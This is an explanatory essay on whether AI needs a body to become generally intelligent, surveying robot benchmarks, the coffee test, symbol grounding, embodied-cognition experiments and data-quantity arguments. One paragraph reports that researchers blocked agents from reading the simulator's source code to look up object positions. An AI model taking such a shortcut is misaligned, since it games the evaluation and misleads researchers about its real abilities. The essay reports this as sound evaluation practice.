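Having a language model run a robot it wasn't trained for is a better test of adaptability. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on running a robot vacuum cleaner that had to help deliver butter in an office. It left out fine movements, such as grasping, to test the models' judgment separately. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning routes in several stages and understanding what the people around them needed. Models with further training in physical reasoning did no better.

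Those were the models of October 2025. Hu and colleagues later connected Claude Code and Codex to a simulated robot arm. Both are general-purpose agents, meaning language models with software that lets them use tools repeatedly. People normally use them for programming, and the researchers did not train them to use robots.

The agent sees the scene with a virtual gripper drawn on top. It can move the virtual gripper and check the result any number of times before sending the real gripper to the same position. The six tasks included turning a stove knob, fitting a square nut over a peg and arranging seven coloured blocks into a rainbow. Each model attempted every task ten times, with the objects in different places. Codex succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

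Sixty successes in sixty attempts is impressive, though a system that fails one time in 20 could do the same with some luck. The agents had up to an hour for most tasks and two hours for the rainbow, and nothing in the scene moved while they computed their next move. So the test shows that Astra can work out what to do with an arm, but not that it can react to a slipping mug. Hu and colleagues also ran five tasks on a real mobile robot.

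The researchers found that agents with general file access might read the simulator's source code to find the objects' exact positions, so they blocked access to that code. Otherwise, they might have credited a model with seeing where objects were when it had looked up their positions.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) looked at where Astra goes wrong. Across 12 sets of robot tasks, Astra had to output the numbers for each movement and write down what the movement was for. A second copy of Astra then judged whether the movement had achieved its purpose.

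Most failures were physical. Grasping was the biggest problem overall, alignment was the main problem in tasks with very tight fits, and collisions were common in cluttered scenes. Astra eventually corrected 57.7% of its failed actions, and about half of its successful attempts at a task included at least one failed action. Attempts with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none, though hard tasks would produce both more failed actions and more failed attempts.

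Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, but Du and colleagues counted a choice as wrong only if it contradicted Astra's own note. If Astra wrote that it would put the mug in the oven and did so, the action counted as a success. The figure therefore shows that Astra follows its plans, but it doesn't show that the plans are sensible or that only Astra's physical control needs work. Astra also judged the actions, though its verdicts closely matched human labels for the 400 actions the researchers checked.

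Butter-Bench had the opposite limitation, because it didn't test grasping and so couldn't detect problems with it. The two studies therefore can't show that planning stopped being a problem between 2025 and 2026. Hu and colleagues' results are better evidence of that, because Astra completed the rainbow and a puzzle about balancing blocks every time, and both required planning.

Du and colleagues also cite several studies in which Astra outperformed models built specifically for robots. This would surprise anyone who took Moravec's paradox to mean that ability with words and symbols is unrelated to ability with objects. It fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that different tasks share planning and correction.

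However, performance depends heavily on how much the interface helps the model. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that a leading general-purpose model succeeded 20% of the time when it had to command the robot's joints directly, and 40% when it could plan several movements at once. It did substantially better when it only had to choose a point in space and other software worked out how to get there. This suggests that the model is good at understanding the scene and the task but has learned relatively little about how robot joints move.

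Google has shown something similar. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes the general-purpose model Argon using a robot arm to turn a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. The arm came with ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place". In another demonstration, Argon controlled a four-legged robot that had to step on a bin's pedal and drop in a drinks can. Argon first built a simulation of the bin and practised in it. These demonstrations come without success rates, but practising in simulation is what one would hope to see from a system that can learn a physical task.

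### Has a robot passed the coffee test?

No robot appears to have passed the full coffee test. Parts of it are now within reach. Robots have tidied kitchens they had never seen, taken down hanging cups and made espresso. But different robots did these tasks under different conditions, and there appears to be no published trial in which one robot entered a stranger's home, found everything it needed and served the coffee.

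The test is demanding because one failure can ruin the whole task. Suppose the task takes 12 physical steps, such as opening a cupboard, filling a jug and carrying the cup. The table shows the chance of completing all 12 if every failed step ends the attempt, and if the robot recovers from 58% of its failures, about the rate Du and colleagues found for Astra.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing without recovery | Chance with recovery |
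|---|---|---|
| 75%, as with the hanging cup | 3% | 26% |
| 96%, as with the brackets | 61% | 82% |
| 99% | 89% | 95% |

These figures combine results from different systems and assume the steps are independent, so they are only a rough guide. The rates for the cup and the brackets also don't come from strangers' kitchens, where a robot would probably do worse. Still, noticing and correcting mistakes helps almost as much as a large improvement in skill, although some mistakes, such as spilling hot coffee on someone, can't be corrected.

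Rachman and colleagues describe versatile robots as still "glitchy", with hands much less dexterous than a person's. They point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day even if it were right 99% of the time. They also quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago, he would have said "Probably not in my lifetime".

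### What would a general robot be?

The survey *Physical AI* uses the term *Physical AGI* for a system that understands and learns broadly, acts reliably in the physical world, and can solve unfamiliar problems in many fields about as well as a capable person. The term names one research goal, so it doesn't settle whether AGI without a body is possible. The survey describes such a system along four dimensions.

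| Dimension | What it means | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The range of tasks, objects, rooms, tools and bodies the system can handle | π0.5 in new homes, and Astra on 12 sets of tasks |
| Depth | How accurately, efficiently and reliably it works within that range | 96% success with brackets, but frequent trouble with grasping |
| Plasticity | How much experience, time, help and risk it takes to learn something new | Google's adaptation to new two-armed robots with under 200 examples |
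| Continuity | Whether what it learns lasts and remains useful | Very little |

A robot could do well on one dimension and badly on another. If it made perfect coffee but could use only one machine, it would have depth without breadth. A robot that learned any machine in five minutes but forgot it overnight would have plasticity without continuity. Hu and colleagues switched off their agents' memory between attempts, which was sensible for a fair comparison but meant the test couldn't measure continuity.

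The number of tasks a robot can do may not show how broad its abilities are. Putting a cup, a jar and a tin on a shelf may count as three tasks but need nearly the same movement, while a wet cup may need a very different grip from a dry one. The survey therefore recommends describing the physical variation a system can handle instead of the number of tasks. By that standard, Google's "more than 200 tasks" could cover a wide range of abilities or a fairly narrow one.

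According to the survey, generality is also always relative to a stated scope, performance standard and budget. For Google's model that adapts to new robots, the scope is two-armed robots and the budget is a few hours and up to about 200 examples. The claim that it adapts is incomplete without a performance standard, because a robot that drops every second mug after 200 examples is much less reliable than one that drops one in a thousand. Any demonstrations and corrections from people also count towards the budget.

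This idea makes LeCun's comparison with the teenager more precise. "Can learn to drive" means very little unless we specify on which roads, how safely and after how many hours of practice.

A task that is new to the tester may not be new to the robot. When a robot succeeds the first time, it may be using what it already knew, which the survey calls *direct transfer*. If it has to adapt but doesn't keep what it learned, that is *episodic adaptation*. The robot has expanded what it can do only if the improvement lasts and its old skills survive. As far as anyone has shown, Astra's second lap of the car park was episodic adaptation. Someone would have to test it there again the following week to show that the improvement lasted.

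### Could it operate a robot from a distance?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like a brain, offers a simpler standard in *“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ* (2024). The FAQ lists things that human brains can do and that future algorithms will be able to do too, including inventing new science and "piloting teleoperated robots with great skill after very little practice". Byrnes doesn't argue for the robot example there, but there is a good case for it.

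Teleoperation allows a person and an AI to be tested on the same robot. If the person succeeds where the AI fails, the hardware can't explain the failure, as with the car driven from another room. The result therefore depends mostly on what the operator knows and can learn.

Developers train vision-language-action models on recordings of people operating robots, so they already have much of the evidence they need to judge whether the hardware caused a failure. Each successful recording shows that the robot, with the gripper it had, could do the task. When the trained model then fails at the same task in the same conditions, the hardware is rarely the best explanation.

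The phrase "after very little practice" also excludes what self-driving cars have achieved. An AI that needed millions of hours to learn to control one robot wouldn't meet the standard, however well it eventually performed.

This standard has some difficulties. Many teleoperation systems copy the movements of the operator's own arms, so even a first-time operator has a lifetime of practice at reaching. That practice is a kind of competence, but an interface new to both candidates would be fairer. Teleoperation also removes much of the sense of touch, so a person may score lower than they would by hand. And someone like J.R., who lost the ability to perform actions but could still recognise them, would fail. Like other physical requirements, the standard works better as evidence of generality than as a condition for every general mind.

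Hu and colleagues have come close to running Byrnes's test. They adapted an interface designed for human operators and had an AI use it instead. Astra did very well with no practice on the robot, although several of the tasks came from public simulations, and its training may have included descriptions of them. To complete the comparison, they would need to test human beginners on the same interface and run a version in which the world keeps changing while the operator decides what to do.

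### Finding the cause of a failure

*Physical AI* gives the example of a drawer that won't open. It may be latched or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip on it. These causes look the same from the outside, but each needs a different response. Pulling gently in another direction can help the robot tell them apart. Researchers can diagnose a failing robot similarly, by changing one thing at a time.

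| Possible cause | What to change | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Let a skilled person operate the same robot | The person fails too |
| Sensors | Tell the model exactly where the objects are | The model now succeeds |
| Delay | Slow the task down, or pause the simulation while the model thinks | The model now succeeds |
| Lack of experience | Allow as much practice as a beginner gets | The model improves quickly |
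| Poor planning | Give the model a good plan that a person wrote | The model now succeeds |
| Poor learning | Correct the other faults and allow more practice | The model keeps making the same mistake |

Hu and colleagues tried something like the fifth change by giving the agents a written list of example gripper positions. The success rate on the simulated tasks rose from 62% to 76% with Claude Code and from 68% to 74% with Codex. The list evidently helped, but most of the remaining failures must have had some other cause.

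A slow response is easy to mistake for poor reasoning. A model that takes five seconds to decide will fail to catch a sliding mug, even if it chooses the right action. Faster computers could fix that without improving the model's reasoning. But the slow version still isn't physically competent, for the same reason that someone who brakes five seconds late shouldn't get a driving licence.

Failures caused by a lack of data are harder to interpret. If a model has never seen a moka pot, we learn little from its first failure to use one, but if it needed 10,000 demonstrations to learn, that would be a weakness in how it learns.

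It is still unclear why Astra has trouble grasping objects. A person who picks up a mug feels it start to slip and squeezes harder, while a robot with only cameras may not detect the slip until the mug has moved. So the cause could be Astra's sensors, its slow reactions or its understanding of how objects behave when gripped. Du and colleagues' labels record that a grasp failed, but not why. Having a few people operate the same grippers with the same cameras, first at normal speed and then as slowly as Astra, would narrow down the cause considerably.

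## Does a mind need a body to become general?

GPT-6 Astra has worked a robot arm and parked a car without ever having had a body of its own. This poses a problem for the view that minds can only grow out of bodies. That view has a long history, and its supporters don't all mean the same thing by it. The *strong claim* is that nothing becomes generally intelligent unless it has, or once had, a body. The *moderate claim* is that a mind without a body can be intelligent but will lack certain concepts or skills. The *weak claim* is only that a body makes learning more efficient.

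The strong claim includes the words "or once had", so a person paralysed in adulthood is not a counterexample to it. Evidence for the weak claim does very little to support the strong one, because a body could make general intelligence easier to develop without being necessary for it.

### How do words get their meaning?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not only to the people who read its output. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his best-known illustration, a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up one character after another, but each definition leads only to more characters.

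The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the same point in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* about an old-fashioned AI program that stores facts as symbols. The program stores the facts that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, and from these it derives that Fluffy is a mammal. If someone replaces "cat" with "g0537" and "mammal" with "g0083", it reaches the same conclusion, because it only checks whether two labels match. The person reading the output has to connect the label with cats.

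*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. The system first learns to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories, and it attaches names to a basic set of those categories. The rest of the language "can be generated by symbol composition alone". For instance, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

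This requires less than a body. Harnad's categories come from sensory input, which a camera could supply, and only the basic set of words has to be learned that way. His argument was also aimed at programs like the one that knows about Fluffy, whereas a language model uses numbers that have been adjusted to fit the way people use words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that the problem remains, because text is made of symbols too. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) quotes a similar complaint from Jacob Browning and LeCun that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words".

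That may be true, but a large library contains far more clues than a dictionary does. Besides definitions of a cup, it has millions of stories and instructions that record what happens when people fill cups, drop them and leave them near the edge of a table. We would have to find out by experiment how much a reader could work out from all this, because the dictionary example doesn't settle it.

### Skills that nobody can write down

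The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, calls the book the most articulate defence of the view that AI needs a body. Dreyfus held that studying intelligence apart from the body makes about as much sense as studying cognition apart from memory. He stressed the importance of know-how, the physical skills that people have but can't state as rules. For example, most cyclists couldn't tell a beginner how to stay upright.

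AI researchers were then trying to write down common sense as a list of facts, and Goertzel uses the word "give" to show why this is hard. If Ben gives Izabela a ball, he no longer has it. But if he gives her a cold, he may still have it, and a woman who gives her husband a child still has the child. Cyc, the largest project of this kind, had well over a million such facts by 2004 and distinguished 14 senses of "in". Goertzel thought it still fell far short of what a small child knows.

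Dreyfus was right that lists wouldn't be enough, but that supports the need for a body only if a body is the only alternative to lists. Language models learn from examples instead. Nobody has to state the rule about balls and colds for them, because they can learn it from enough sentences in which people pass on balls and colds.

Brooks drew the more practical lesson that engineers should begin with action. In 1985 he designed robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and the third made it explore. Each layer linked sensing to movement, and the engineers added a new one only when those below it worked. The robots had no central store of symbols that needed a meaning. Complex intelligence was supposed to develop later on top of simple competence, much as it did in evolution.

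This work was a commercial success, leading by Brooks's account to more than 20 million robots in people's homes, but none of those robots became generally intelligent. Four decades without that result don't refute the idea, since Brooks counts three times that researchers abandoned neural networks before they worked. But machines have now reached abstract thought by starting from text, and only afterwards begun to control robots, which should not have happened if building up from movement were the only way.

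*Embodied cognition* is a family of theories in which the body takes part in thinking. Supporters often point to language. Goertzel notes that many of our words for abstract relations are spatial, as when people get "through" a bad year or stand "by" a friend. He suggests that we learn to reason about such relations by first handling real objects that are in, on and behind one another.

Chalmers separates strong versions of these theories, in which all thinking involves the body or the senses, from weak versions, in which some of it does. The reviews he cites favour the weak versions and suggest that people think about abstract subjects such as mathematics in a form that isn't tied to any one sense. Even if every human concept turned out to have a bodily basis, that would only show how humans think, and a machine could still develop the same abilities in a different way.

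### The kittens in the carousel

Supporters of these theories often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other in step with it, so both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused the changes in what it saw. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens gave no sign that they could.

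In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and his colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The same kitten later passed the test with the first eye and failed with the second. This makes it unlikely that the passengers in the original experiment were simply too timid or sluggish to respond.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had been bored. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth without walking, but kittens that had spent as long in the light with less reason to pay attention did not learn to. Boredom could also explain why some kittens passed with only one eye, since the other eye had seen only during the dull rides.

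Studies of people wearing prisms that shift their view to one side also conflict on whether adaptation requires active movement. Held's volunteers adapted when they walked but not when they rode in a wheelchair, even if they controlled it themselves. Several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving at all.

Taken at face value, the kitten experiment supports the moderate claim for one skill in one species. It can't support the strong claim, because the passenger kittens had bodies too and the experiment only compared acting with watching. A kitten that misjudges a drop may also be intelligent in other ways. But the passenger is a fairly good model of an AI that learns from video. Such an AI would miss something important about space if Held and Hein were right, but if Walk and colleagues were right, it could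 learn a lot by watching, provided it attended to the right things.

### How much does a small child see?

LeCun is betting on watching, and his best-known argument is about quantity. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version. A large language model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has about two million fibres in the two optic nerves. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

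16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is nearly 60 times as much as the text, and LeCun rounded it to 50. By 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and said a four-year-old had seen about the same amount. The new figure for the child follows from assuming one byte per second in each fibre instead of ten, and that change removed most of the child's fiftyfold lead.

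The assumption is hard to check. Some estimates put the total flow through the optic nerves at only 1 to 10 megabits per second. The table compares each possibility with LeCun's newer figure for text.

| Assumed flow through the optic nerves | Bytes seen by age four | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per second in each fibre | 1.2 × 10^15 | 12 times as much |
| 1 byte per second in each fibre | 1.2 × 10^14 | About the same |
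| 10 megabits per second in total | 7 × 10^13 | About 70% |
| 1 megabit per second in total | 7 × 10^12 | About 7% |

A more serious difficulty is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At one byte per second in each fibre, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, as many as in 12,000 long books. Almost all of this is repetition. Text also contains repetition, but much less.

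LeCun replies that a system that learns by predicting what comes next needs some repetition, because it can't learn from events that never form a pattern. Seeing a thousand spoons fall teaches a child about gravity in a way that seeing one could not. This is a good reason to think video is useful, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one can compare a child with a language model by counting bytes. LeCun's own method discards most of the bytes. He explained in his conversation with Manyika that nobody can predict every pixel of a video, so he trains systems to ignore the unpredictable details and predict only a summary of the scene.

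The abilities of people born blind are another problem for the argument. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If the quantity of data made people intelligent, a child without sight should be at a great disadvantage in every subject, but blind people are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. The commenter added that a fair count would have to include the pictures that today's models train on.

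For language, by contrast, children get far less data than models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. The model in LeCun's earlier calculation was trained on about 7.5 trillion, or 125,000 times as many. Children may need so few words partly because they can see and handle what the words are about. This is probably the best evidence for the weak claim, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from having a body, because children also inherit a brain that evolved to learn language and have parents who answer them.

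### What Brin said about the physical world

On 3 June 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin took questions at AGI House, a meeting place for AI entrepreneurs in California. The transcript, *Sergey Brin* (2026), includes an audience question about how world models could help to reach AGI. A few weeks later, Liang (2026) reported on the session under the headline *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, which made Brin sound like an ally of LeCun.

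Brin's answer, reported in Chinese by Yara (2026) in *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦*, was more conditional than the headline because it depended on the definition of AGI. He said he tended to think of AGI as AI that can improve itself, but that people who define it as AI that can do anything a person can do might be more correct. Under the second definition, an AI would certainly have to understand the physical world, interact with it, and imagine how an action would change things. World models would then be the key, if the definition was meant to include robots.

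This is an answer to the definitional question. If AGI has to do everything people do, it has to cook and drive. Brin didn't say that an AI needs a body before it can become good at anything else. By the definition he tends to use himself, an AI could qualify as AGI by doing AI research on a computer.

A remark he made earlier in the session is more relevant to learning. He said that training Google's models to process images can also make them better at geometry problems written in words. That would be a small benefit of the kind the weak claim predicts, and the models got it from pictures, without a body.

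### The case for minds without bodies

In 2004, Goertzel thought that a body was "valuable but not necessary", but that trying to build an AGI without one would be foolish. A body lets a learner learn many things at once. An infant who reaches for an apple is learning what apples are like, how to plan a movement and where its own body ends. Goertzel also thought that robot builders had concentrated on the wrong sense. He would have preferred a "digital Helen Keller", a robot with sensitive skin all over, to the usual machine with a camera and a few bump sensors.

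He proposed a *post-embodied* AI, which would have one or more bodies, real or simulated, but would also learn from conversation and from stored knowledge it had not gained through a body. For example, it could be told that when X gives Y to Z, Z then has Y, and discover the exception about colds for itself.

Goertzel also suspected that teaching an AI by conversation alone would be painfully slow. Learning from ordinary text seemed no easier to him, because a machine would need common sense to understand the text and would need to understand the text to get common sense. Language models acquired both together by predicting words in enormous quantities of text. He was closer to right about the effort required, if it is measured in words. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to get through the 10 trillion tokens in LeCun's earlier calculation.

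Chalmers questions the strong claim that a being can think only if it has at some point been able to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything, even its own body, and has no mental pictures. He sees no contradiction in such a being working out that one plus one is two, or proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If such a being is possible, thought in general doesn't require senses.

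One objection is that human thinking might depend on a hidden process that needs senses, so the pure thinker would only be doing something that resembles thinking. Chalmers calls that activity "schminking" and replies that a machine that schminked well would be on a par with a person who thinks. That seems right for intelligence, though not necessarily for consciousness.

Imagining a pure thinker, like imagining a brain in a vat, doesn't show how such a mind could come about. Chalmers thinks that a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. His second character, who also lacks ordinary senses but can exchange messages in words, is a more useful case for AI. This being could learn a great deal about the world by hearsay, which is how most of us know about Julius Caesar. It could even think about water or Barack Obama, because the people who taught it those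 words had been in contact with the real things.

Chalmers concedes part of the moderate claim. Neither character could fully grasp what red looks like or have a dancer's understanding of dancing. They would know space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as something one moves through.

Not knowing what red looks like and not knowing how to ride a bicycle are different kinds of limit. The first is mainly a gap in experience, which matters a lot to the question of consciousness but might never affect what a system can do. The second is a gap in ability that testers can look for, and only gaps of this kind bear on whether a machine is generally intelligent.

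Even there, text seems to carry more than one might expect. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues on models trained on text about colours and directions, which represent colours in nearly the same arrangement as models also trained on pictures. Orange, for example, might fall between red and yellow in both. He also mentions work in which researchers adapted a text model's representations to control a body after brief training. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input, the two versions did about equally well on exams such as law school admission tests.

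The GPT-4 comparison is weak evidence about spatial reasoning, since lawyers seldom have to picture shapes, and it is compatible with what Brin said about geometry. For physics, some of the best evidence comes from LeCun's side. According to The Next Web, he says his company's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens on the screen. Those models have learned something about how objects behave without ever touching one.

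### What research mathematics shows

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The result also settles several other famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle so that it points in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

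General-purpose models that do advanced mathematics also write essays and software, and they work out the rules of games they have never seen. A chess program doesn't need a body either, but it can only play chess, so a supporter of the strong claim can't easily dismiss the models' mathematics as the same kind of speciality. There are still good reasons to doubt that these models are fully general, such as their trouble with long-term memory. To keep the strong claim, someone would need to show that these failures come from the lack of a body, which nobody has done.

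The Kakeya problem is an interesting case because it sounds physical. Mathematicians may well begin by imagining a real needle on a real table. But nobody has experience of turning a needle in seven dimensions, so at some point people also have to reason from the mathematical structure alone, without bodily intuition. OpenAI's models apparently made enough progress by working with that structure. This is what Chalmers would expect, and it suggests that deep reasoning about space doesn't depend on having moved through it.

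None of this weakens the moderate claim. A system can reason about objects and still be unable to handle them, and grasping was the most common cause of Astra's failures with robots.

The models also learned from people who had bodies. When a mathematician writes that a wave "spreads out" or that two tubes "nearly touch", the words convey some of what the writer knows from seeing and handling things. OpenAI's models may have learned from pictures as well. So the proof is good evidence that a learner doesn't need a body of its own, but it doesn't show whether a mind could become general without learning from people who had bodies. That question matters little to engineers, because they can use the text that already exists.

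### Would video or a simulated body be enough?

The arguments for embodiment ask for different things, so video and simulation would satisfy some and not others.

| Argument | Video | A simulated body |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad: basic words need a link to what one senses | Probably enough, if words come with the pictures | Enough for things the simulation shows accurately |
| Dreyfus: intelligence rests on bodily skill | Not enough | Perhaps, if the skills carry over to real bodies |
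| Brooks: intelligence has to be built up from action in the real world | Not enough | Only as far as the simulation is accurate |
| Held and Hein: a learner has to cause what it sees | Not enough | Enough |
| LeCun: a learner needs rich data about the physical world | Mostly enough | Enough, if the simulation is rich |

The answer for LeCun is "mostly" because the world models he wants to build predict what follows from an action. A learner watching a film of someone pushing a glass off a table sees what happened but has to guess how hard the person pushed. If it has a simulated body, it chooses the push itself and knows exactly how hard it pushed.

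A learner that practises in a simulation will pick up the simulation's mistakes. If mugs bounce there instead of breaking, for example, it will learn to handle them carelessly. Goertzel wrote that the virtual worlds of 2004 were useful for learning relations such as "in" and "behind" but were much poorer than reality. They have improved a great deal since then. Google calls Genie 4, its latest world model, a "key stepping stone" to AGI, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*. TechRadar itself argues that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one.

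### What result would decide between the three claims?

The cleanest experiment would train four copies of the same system from scratch with equal computing power. One copy would get only text. A second would get text and video, a third would also control a simulated body, and a fourth would control a real robot. Testers would then give all four unfamiliar physical and non-physical tasks through the same interfaces and record how much practice each needed.

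If the strong claim is true, the copy trained on text would never be able to learn a wide range of new tasks, however much it read, while the copies with bodies would. If the text copy did well in general but stayed behind at a skill such as grasping, and more reading didn't close the gap, the moderate claim would be true of that skill. If it caught up on every task but needed far more data, only the weak claim would be true. If the copies hardly differed, all three claims would be false.

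The testers would need to finish the non-physical tasks before the text copy starts practising on a robot. Once it starts, it has a body, and a supporter of the strong claim could say that the robot made it general. The testers should also say in advance which skills they expect the text copy to lack. Otherwise anyone defending the moderate claim can always find one more skill that it hasn't mastered.

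Steven Byrnes suggests a similar test in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of practice in real cars. He says no existing program would then drive as well as a person. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive that well from about two years of varied driving. Success in Byrnes's test would show that simulation and video are enough for driving. Testing whether they are necessary would also require giving the same 30 hours to a copy that had only read.

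Even if the text copy succeeded completely, it might have relied on the physical experience of the people who wrote its training text. Someone could test that by removing every description of the physical world from the text, leaving little besides mathematics, logic and computer code. The resulting system would know almost nothing about people or places, so most ordinary tests would be unfair to it, but one could still measure how quickly it learned the rules of an abstract game it had never played.
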